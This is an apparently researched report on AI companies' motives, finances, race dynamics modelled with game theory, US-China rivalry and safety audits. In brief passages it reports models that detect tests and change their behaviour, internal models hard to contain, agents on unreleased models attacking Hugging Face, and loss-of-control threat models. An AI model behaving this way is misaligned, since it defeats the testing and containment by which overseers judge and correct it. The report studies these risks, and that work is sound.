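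Keeping AI out of the hands of dictators is a good reason to protect models from theft and stay ahead, but a much weaker reason to go as fast as possible. Even if a democratic country wins, power could still become dangerously concentrated. In his essay, Amodei ranks AI companies as the next risk after governments, because they control large data centres and could influence many millions of users.

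### Curiosity and ambition

Some researchers have given a less noble reason, the appeal of discovery. In 2015 *The New Yorker* reported a conversation in which Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google, said governments would use AI to terrorise people. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

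Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, showed the same excitement in a July 2017 email. He compared AI research to physics, with fast computers as its particle accelerators, and asked how to build systems that are curious and can discover the causes of things, as scientists do. With enough money, he wrote, OpenAI had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". Besides this scientific ambition, the email shows a wish to be the people who decide how AGI begins.

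Hendrycks (2026) alleges in *Suicidal Compassion* that some utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. Some individuals may well think this way, but in the emails that OpenAI published, its founders wrote mainly about avoiding control by one person, beating Google and raising money.

### What the founders said in private

Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its original non-profit structure. Fortune (2026) reported that a jury rejected his claims on 18 May 2026, after two hours, because he had filed them too late. The jury did not decide whether his accusations were true. But the case made private emails and Brockman's journal public, so people can compare them with what OpenAI said at the time.

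The best-known line is Brockman's, from August or September 2017 (reports differ): "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He worried that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both the founders' ability to choose and "the economics", according to Fortune (2026). At the trial, he testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026).

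Brockman and Sutskever made a similar admission in an email to Musk and Altman on 20 September 2017. They said they had let the idea of making money in two or three years "drive our decisions", and so had failed to object when Musk asked for control. They now refused to give it to him, because OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and Musk could become the dictator. They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

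By November, Brockman was worrying about honesty. He wrote in his journal that the founders could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A B-corp is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose.) OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) says that this passage was about terms Musk had proposed, and that the founders turned them down because accepting would have been deceptive. That is a plausible reading of the full entry, but Fortune reports that Brockman wrote it after a meeting in which he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a non-profit. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI confirmed the journal was real but did not address the line about $1 billion.

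Two months later, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground" and that it should try its best to remain a non-profit. OpenAI announced a for-profit arm in March 2019. An October 2022 email quoted in Willison (2026) shows another private motive. Altman told the board that releasing a small model for anyone to run would discourage others from releasing similar ones and make it harder for new projects to get funding.

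These documents are strong evidence that money, control and beating rivals influenced OpenAI's decisions. They are also evidence that the founders' fears were real, since Altman and Musk were already discussing the danger of Google building AGI when OpenAI had no product to sell. People can want both to protect humanity and to become billionaires. The documents are less useful for judging how much each motive mattered, because the two sides in a lawsuit chose which extracts to highlight and a journal records passing thoughts. They also contain very little about the motives of people at Anthropic, Google or Meta.

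### Dissent from inside

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Within days, the post had more than 160 million views.

Coxon thought OpenAI kept building because many of its staff had not fully grasped what was at stake for civilisation. Anthropic, he said, understood the danger but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so it had to get there first. Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports that he called this a "hubristic gamble" and objected to a company making such a decision in its internal chat. He thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

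Hubinger, by then Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied the next day that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

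In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) reports that Amodei then told CNN he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. They differ on the remedy, since Amodei wants to slow progress without halting it. As paddo points out, the dispute is more about who should decide what to do than about the danger.

Coxon had joined Anthropic only in July and worked on training models, not on safety, so he had limited experience of how the company made decisions. The support of colleagues who had been there longer is better evidence that he described its thinking fairly, but not evidence that their predictions are right. Gary Marcus thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI will soon do but still finds his account of how the companies think plausible and disturbing. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* adds that insiders have no real basis for their exact odds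 of extinction. Hubinger's 10% is best understood as a statement of how worried he is.

Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said people close to the technology tend to become more concerned as they gain seniority. Senior staff may worry more because they know more. But a safety-minded company may also promote people who worry, and people who think the risk is exaggerated may prefer to work elsewhere.

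In November the concern was about particular models. More than two dozen sources told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep the best models for internal use. Some told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety.

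The report has enough sources that it's hard to dismiss as the view of a few unhappy people. But the sources were anonymous, and "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The second point is important because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on unreleased models.

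### Is the talk of danger marketing?

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that sceptics have long suspected AI companies of talking about catastrophe to make their products seem powerful. Benthall (2026) points out in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* that the latest warnings came when the companies were about to sell shares to the public.

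Coxon denied that the fears were a "marketing stunt". He said that executives tone down their language for the press and sound more frightened in private. OpenAI's founders were discussing these fears as early as 2015, which supports him. Many researchers with nothing to sell are worried too. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that in the large survey by Grace and colleagues, the median researcher gave human extinction or a similarly bad outcome a 5% to 10% chance, depending on the question's wording. Warnings can also hurt AI companies. According to Business Today, investors sold AI shares when Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slowdown in September.

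Sincere warnings can still be good for business. Thompson writes that Coxon had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. That reputation therefore helped the company hire someone to train more powerful models. Customers and governments may also trust a company more for being open about the dangers.

People can also be honest about their reasons and still be wrong about them. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. An AI researcher with a fascinating job and valuable shares may sincerely believe that the world needs careful people developing the most advanced systems, without noticing that the belief suits their interests. Amodei himself calls the trillions of dollars to be made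 from AI "the trap", because they make it so hard for anyone to impose limits.

Developers' motives are hard to infer from their actions, because a developer who is afraid of careless rivals and one who mainly wants money or discoveries will both keep building. Their behaviour would differ if every serious rival agreed to stop and outsiders could check that they had. The developer who only feared rivals could then stop too, while the other would look for reasons to continue. Amodei's plan doesn't fully match either case. Even with worldwide coordination, he wants development to continue, more slowly, because he also wants the cures AI could bring.

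## Profit and rivalry: company accounts and models of a race

Financial costs and competition can push an AI developer to release stronger models sooner than it otherwise would, whatever its leaders want. Anthropic's accounts show how large these costs have become. Economists and philosophers have studied the rivalry between developers using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

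### What the companies earn and owe

Anthropic disclosed its finances to sell shares to the public. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) covers its amended filing of 2 November. OpenAI's figures are less certain because they come from press reports, such as The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports how much capital each company raised in the spring.

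| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17 billion | About $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating result, same quarter | Profit of $2.5 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion |
| Capital raised, spring 2026 | $65 billion | $122 billion |
| Valuation at that time | $965 billion | $852 billion |

Adjusted figures leave out some costs, such as those that involve no cash. Companies choose their own adjustments, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

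Anthropic's revenue was $4.73 billion in the first quarter, according to Fortune (2026), and $11.56 billion in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). It made an unadjusted operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. The company blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing capacity secured through short-term deals, which cost much more than long contracts. Without $2 billion in charges for matching donations, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion that quarter.

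Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it involved no cash. Much of the loss came from a rise in the company's valuation. Anthropic had borrowed money through convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as the valuation rose, and accounting rules required the company to record that increase as a loss.

Future spending creates greater pressure. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion is due within 12 months. About $447.5 billion is due before December 2030, and the rest extends to 2045, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

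At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, slightly less than its commitments for the coming year. After that, the commitments average nearly $120 billion a year until late 2030. Anthropic can meet them if its revenue keeps growing, but not if revenue stays flat.

### From fixed bills to stronger models

Suppose a developer has $100 of revenue, $70 of computing costs that it can't cancel and $20 of other costs, leaving a profit of $10. If a rival's better model attracts a quarter of its customers, revenue falls to $75 while costs stay at $90, and the profit becomes a loss of $15. Because the developer has already signed for its chips, its best hope is to win the customers back, usually with a better model of its own.

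The need for new capital adds to the pressure, because a company that still needs outside money has a strong reason to show investors a new model when sales stall. In May, investors valued Anthropic at about 50 times its annualised first-quarter revenue, a price that makes sense only if they expect years of fast growth. By its adjusted figures, OpenAI spent about $21 billion in the third quarter and took in $10 billion in revenue. If its cash spending matched the adjusted loss, the $122 billion it raised in March would last less than three years. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company's annualised revenue was roughly flat in October and November, at about $50 billion. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

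The accounts also contain some evidence that Anthropic could afford to slow down. The company said in its filing that customers had consistently wanted more computing than it could supply. The same chips can train new models or serve customers, so Anthropic could train less and sell more, at least until its models fell behind. Some of its commitments are also flexible. The investment firm InterCapital reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing under a contract that either side can end with 90 days' notice.

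### Who could make Anthropic change course

Public shareholders will have almost no control over Anthropic. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes two separate sources of control:

- The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Its trustees may not directly hold company stock.
- The seven co-founders hold a single share, through a company of their own, that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

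The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing this vote. Their control ends if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but Anthropic can amend it.

Under this structure, Anthropic could hold back a profitable model, turn down a customer or spend more on safety, and angry shareholders could not vote the directors out. They could still sell their shares, which would make it harder for the company to raise money and to attract staff whose pay includes stock. Anthropic would also still have to pay its computing bills. The structure gives directors the same protection if they decide to speed up.

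### The fall in AI shares

Investors could restrain developers by refusing to pay for more chips. A fall in technology shares in autumn 2026 partly tested this. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

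The fall didn't visibly slow the release of new models. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 four days after the worst day, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the following week. But both companies had trained these models well before the fall. If money becomes harder to raise, the effect should appear later, in smaller data centres and fewer large training runs.

Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reports that investors worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. They weren't reacting to the danger of the models. A developer can answer doubts about returns by releasing more products. A market that falls at the prospect of slower growth, as it did after September's calls for a slowdown, will limit unprofitable spending but won't reward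 caution.

### "Racing to the precipice"

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, wrote the best-known early model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can gain speed by taking fewer precautions. The model has four main quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
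- Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI then works safely with probability *s*.
- Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team builds a safe AI. At *e* = 1, losing is as bad as disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives:

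s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

More teams or more enmity therefore means less safety. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
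| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about rivals can increase the risk, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind takes fewer precautions to stay ahead. Extra teams, which usually add to the risk, can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then skimp on precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

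The model leaves out two possibilities that matter in practice. Teams choose once and can't respond to one another, so none can offer to slow down if the others do. In the model, disaster is also never worse than losing to the most hated rival, which someone who thinks AI could kill everyone would be unlikely to accept.

### How bad would disaster have to be?

A simple example with two labs and invented numbers shows what changes when disaster can be much worse than losing. The prize is worth 100. A disaster destroys the prize, and each lab loses a further amount, D. Each lab can either race or pace, which means slowing down so that safeguards can keep up. If only one lab races, it takes the prize nine times in ten.

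| Choices | Chance of disaster | Expected result for the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 5% | 0.95 × 50 − 0.05D |
| Both race | 30% | 0.70 × 50 − 0.30D |
| This lab races, the other paces | 20% | 0.80 × 90 − 0.20D |
| This lab paces, the other races | 20% | 0.80 × 10 − 0.20D |

If the other lab paces, racing is better when 72 − 0.2D is more than 47.5 − 0.05D, which means that D is below about 163. If the other lab races, racing is better when D is below 270. Three values of D show how the results differ:

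| | D = 100 | D = 200 | D = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 42.5 | 37.5 | 32.5 |
| Both race | 5 | −25 | −55 |
| Lab that races alone | 52 | 32 | 12 |
| Lab that paces alone | −12 | −32 | −52 |
| Best choice | Always race | Do what the other lab does | Always pace |

At D = 100 the labs face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, but if both race, each gets 5 instead of the 42.5 it would get if both paced. At D = 300 the labs need no agreement, because each does better by pacing even if its rival races.

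At D = 200, a lab should pace if it thinks there is at least a 56% chance that the other will pace too. That threshold is 91% at D = 170 and 13% at D = 250. A small change in how bad disaster seems can therefore affect a lab's decision as much as a large improvement in inspection.

D is only what the lab itself would lose. A company can't lose more than it owns, so leaders who think only about its value would treat a disaster that killed a million strangers much like bankruptcy. Leaders who include their own lives, or everyone else's, would use a far larger D. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. If they meant it, the case in the example where racing is always best does not describe their companies.

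### Rivals that can respond

Real competitors make more than one decision, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. The firms care only about profit, which a disaster would end permanently.

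They find the same three cases as in the example. Racing is the only stable outcome if the risk is low, both racing and pacing are stable if it is moderate, and only pacing is stable if it is high. In the simplest version, where the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, the thresholds between these cases depend on how much racing adds to profit growth. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that racing adds 30 percentage points a year to a firm's profit growth and a rival's racing takes away 20, so each firm gains 10 points if both race. Racing is then the only stable outcome when the yearly risk rate is below 10%, and pacing is the only one when it is above 30%.

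A 5% yearly risk of disaster would horrify most people, but these firms would race anyway. Both earn more by racing, even after accounting for that risk, because almost all the harm would fall on people outside the firms. So unlike the labs in the prisoner's dilemma, neither firm would want an agreement not to race.

When the risk is moderate, a firm can deter its rival from racing by threatening to race in response. This works only if the firm can quickly detect that its rival is racing. In one version of the model, new systems stay hidden inside a firm for a fixed time before release. The longer this delay, the larger the lead a firm can build by racing in secret, and beyond a certain delay the threat no longer prevents a race. This is a practical problem for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose strongest models are unreleased.

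Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, while here it makes restraint easier. The results are compatible because the information arrives at different times. If a developer has only one decision to make, knowing that a rival is close gives it a reason to hurry. When developers can see a rival speed up and respond, the rival has less reason to speed up because it expects that response.

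Even then, more information doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart, and its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. Each firm would like to stop second. With faster detection, a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop. At moderate levels of trust, modest gains in detection speed can therefore make an early stop less likely, though very fast detection makes it possible again. With too little trust, both firms race until disaster happens.

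### What one careful company can achieve

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much competition might add to the danger. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable.

| Situation | Months the period lasts | Chance of catastrophe |
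|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 28 | 53% |
| Three labs race | 18 | 75% |
| Four labs race | 15 | 81% |
| One of three labs slows sharply | – | 57% |
| One rule slows all three | 69 | 6% |

Labs race in this model for two reasons. The first lab to finish is more likely to win the market, and a lab with a year's lead over two equal rivals wins 55% of the time. Each of the three labs also considers only a third of the risk it creates, because the others bear the rest. As a result, a lab will delay another month only if that reduces the total risk measure by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough.

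If one company holds back, its rivals cut the share of their computing used for research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls only about a quarter as much as it would under the common rule. If every lab instead raises the share of its computing used for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs also race faster, so the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%.

The numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of competition so that labs would spend half their computing on research. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a fast race, not that it is this strong. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule still reduces it to about 4%, but competition for the market explains less of the difference.

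Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if each published all its discoveries immediately, because no lab could get ahead. Real companies publish late and keep their best work private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

All these models assume that competitors calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which repeats the game with AI models, unsafe choices earn more in each round but raise the chance of losing everything at the end, and the race lasts nine rounds on average.

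People who fell behind in the game chose unsafe development more often. The data didn't support the expected difference in behavior between the high-risk and low-risk versions, which fits poorly with any theory that the size of the danger decides whether people race. But a disaster in this game ruins only the company that took the risk, so players had no reason to fear their rival's recklessness.

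### Are the United States and China racing?

Developers often justify speed by pointing to China. Evidence that America is racing is easy to find, at least among its companies. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for one year. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended that the US acquire AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The government's behaviour has been less consistent. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that the government repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The US would be unlikely to sell its rival this equipment if it expected the winner to dominate the world.

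The evidence about China is mixed:

| Evidence that China is racing to AGI | Evidence that it isn't |
|---|---|
| Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. | Most Chinese developers talk less about AGI and compete on other goals. |
| Alibaba has announced more than $53 billion of investment. | Many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit. |
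| The state builds computing centres and funds research programmes. | The government's "AI+" plan aims to spread AI through industries such as manufacturing and healthcare. |

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that China is racing. On this account, the state supplies computing and sets standards, and expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products. China could then pursue AGI and practical uses at the same time.

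The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) disputes the view that China is racing to build AGI. Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, describes AI+ as a plan to spread AI throughout the economy, society and government. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* examines a meeting between Premier Li Qiang and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, who talks about AGI. The government report they reportedly discussed promoted AI-enabled phones and computers. ChinaTalk concludes that if Liang was hoping for a national AGI project, he seems to have left without one. MERICS, a research institute that studies China, doubts that even AI+ will succeed unless it raises productivity.

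The evidence against a state-led Chinese race to superintelligence is stronger than the evidence for one, because it concerns what the government has funded and ordered, while much of the case for a race relies on statements by a few executives. However, a secret laboratory is harder to observe than a plan for factories, and much of this evidence dates from 2025. China can also follow closely without trying to be first, since its companies could copy each American advance within months and still put most of their effort into products.

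Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who judges that people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. They compare this with earlier cases in which groups exaggerated a foreign threat because they would profit from the response. American AI companies do benefit when officials think regulation would help China, though some of the companies' leaders surely believe that it would.

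### "The Manhattan Trap"

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race would be self-defeating even if China wanted one. They begin by accepting what supporters of a race believe, that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. From these beliefs they derive three dangers:

1. **War.** A country that is losing has a strong reason to attack its rival's data centres or chip factories before the project is finished. If superintelligence could disable nuclear weapons, waiting would be worse.
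2. **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat the Chinese army could also defeat the country that built it. To give a decisive advantage it would have to improve very quickly, which leaves little time to develop ways of controlling it.
3. **Loss of democracy.** The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own citizens that their country had over its enemies.

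Supporters of a race can answer the first two dangers by saying that superintelligence would be less powerful or arrive more gradually. But in that case other countries could keep up, and coming first would matter much less. The argument is therefore a good answer to people who want a race for military dominance, but a weaker one to companies, which can want to be first simply because the market is valuable.

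Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a question of trust. In their illustrative numbers, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country then does better by holding back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. They infer that an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect. This conclusion depends heavily on the low value of racing alone. In the two-lab example, where that value is high, a lab could need to be as much as 91% confident that its rival will hold back.

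They also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from ordinary uses of AI, so that inspectors could look for it without seeing much else. That now seems doubtful, because companies train their most advanced models on the same kinds of chips they use to serve customers, and the next commercial model may be a step towards superintelligence.

Countries also differ in how close they are to winning. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) compare two states that can each pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both race when they are almost level and don't greatly fear losing control, and both pause when that fear is great enough. In between, the leader may pause for safety while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. A pause by a confident leader can therefore fail even when the leader's reasoning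 is sound. A mutual pause is easier if winning brings a smaller advantage, or if there is some doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

Roussel and colleagues stress that governments act on the danger they perceive, which may differ from the real one. Governments also act on their beliefs about each other, which may be wrong too. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel forced to if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted. An American crash programme would then give Chinese leaders good reason to start their own.

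## Audits, incidents and polls: is enough attention paid to the consequences?

Critics accuse AI developers of neglecting the consequences of their work, but disagree about which matter most. Some fear a catastrophe caused by future systems, while others think talk of catastrophe distracts from harm that AI is already doing. A third group says fear itself is the problem, because it delays useful technology and helps large companies keep out small ones.

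### What critics say developers neglect

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told the broadcaster TVW that developers are trying to build superintelligence without knowing how to do it safely. Yoshua Bengio, chair of the International AI Safety Report (2026), was milder, calling the gap between the pace of AI and the ability to put safeguards in place "a critical challenge". The report, to which more than 100 experts contributed, also found that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour, so a model that passes a safety test may still be unsafe.

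Anthropic and OpenAI accept much of this. Their main answer is that researchers need powerful models to learn how to control them.

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres object to the goal of AGI itself. They argue that engineers can't properly test a system meant to do everything, because testing a product requires knowing what it is for. They also say that promises to benefit humanity help companies avoid responsibility for systems that already harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that such a vague goal creates an illusion of agreement and shuts out many of the people AI affects. They want researchers to name specific goals and let more people help choose them.

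The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, has a similar complaint about regulation. Its managing director, Sarah Myers West, said in 2023 in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* that OpenAI asked for rules on AGI or on models above some threshold, which would have excluded everything the company was already selling.

West's criticism is fair, since a rule about future models doesn't help someone a hiring program has wrongly rejected. But the criticism doesn't show that the future danger is small, and a company can neglect both present and future harms. Amodei isn't ignoring job losses or the power of AI companies, since he has written about both, but preventing these harms is much harder than writing about them.

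Yann LeCun thinks people exaggerate the risk of an AI takeover. TVW quotes him as saying that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will stand between people and all the information they receive. Other sceptics worry that strict rules would favour the largest companies, which can best afford to comply. A common answer is to exempt small companies by applying the rules only to the most powerful models. But West objected to this kind of threshold because it can also exempt products that millions of people already use.

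Geoffrey Hinton takes the risk of a takeover more seriously than LeCun does. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that Hinton told the BBC a 10% chance of extinction seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", though nobody really knows how to make a sensible one.

### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known comparison of developers' safety practices. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, test results and the companies' survey answers up to 3 June 2026. One area, "existential safety", covers preparation for AI that could threaten humanity.

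| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
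| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Eight of the companies also had grades from winter 2025. Four of those companies' grades fell, three stayed the same and only Meta's improved. The weakest area was existential safety, in which six companies failed and none did better than a D+.

The index depends heavily on the judgment of its seven reviewers, who choose their own weights for the indicators. The institute publishes only the averages, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed. It is also a campaigning organisation that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, and two of the reviewers founded campaigning groups. But a strict panel would lower every grade, so these affiliations give more reason to doubt Anthropic's C+ than its ranking above xAI.

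Companies also get better grades if they disclose more, because ten of the 37 indicators are about sharing information and reviewers can't give credit for work they don't know about. Mistral may therefore do more for safety than its grades suggest. But the public can reasonably expect a company to describe the precautions it asks them to trust.

The reviewers criticised even Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that around 120 girls died. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but that use in such a strike "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human made the final decision. Human approval is a limited safeguard if the person has little time to check what the system recommends,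 and it lets Anthropic keep its own rules without knowing what its model did.

### Promises and budgets

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all promised to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. By June 2026, all four had weakened or dropped these pledges, and some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, said the companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

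Companies defend such conditions by arguing that stopping alone only helps less careful rivals. But these conditions make the pledge harder to enforce, because a company can nearly always point to a rival that hasn't stopped.

Other parts of the policies have become stronger. Google DeepMind's policy now covers manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company, and Anthropic has committed to outside audits. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller policies to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. Companies thus seem to have responded to regulation by covering more risks on paper, and to competition by promising less about when they would stop.

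Good policies also need someone with the authority to enforce them. The reviewers want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement, and they found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

Outsiders know very little about how much money and staff the companies devote to safety. OpenAI made one of the few public promises in July 2023, when it said it would give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team researching how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team less than a year later. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received that share.

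Even honest figures on safety work would be hard to compare. Training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and easier to sell, so one company might count the work as safety and another as product development. An auditor can learn more by checking the evidence for a particular safety claim.

### METR's review of a risk report

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, along with some unpublished material. Anthropic had argued in the report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

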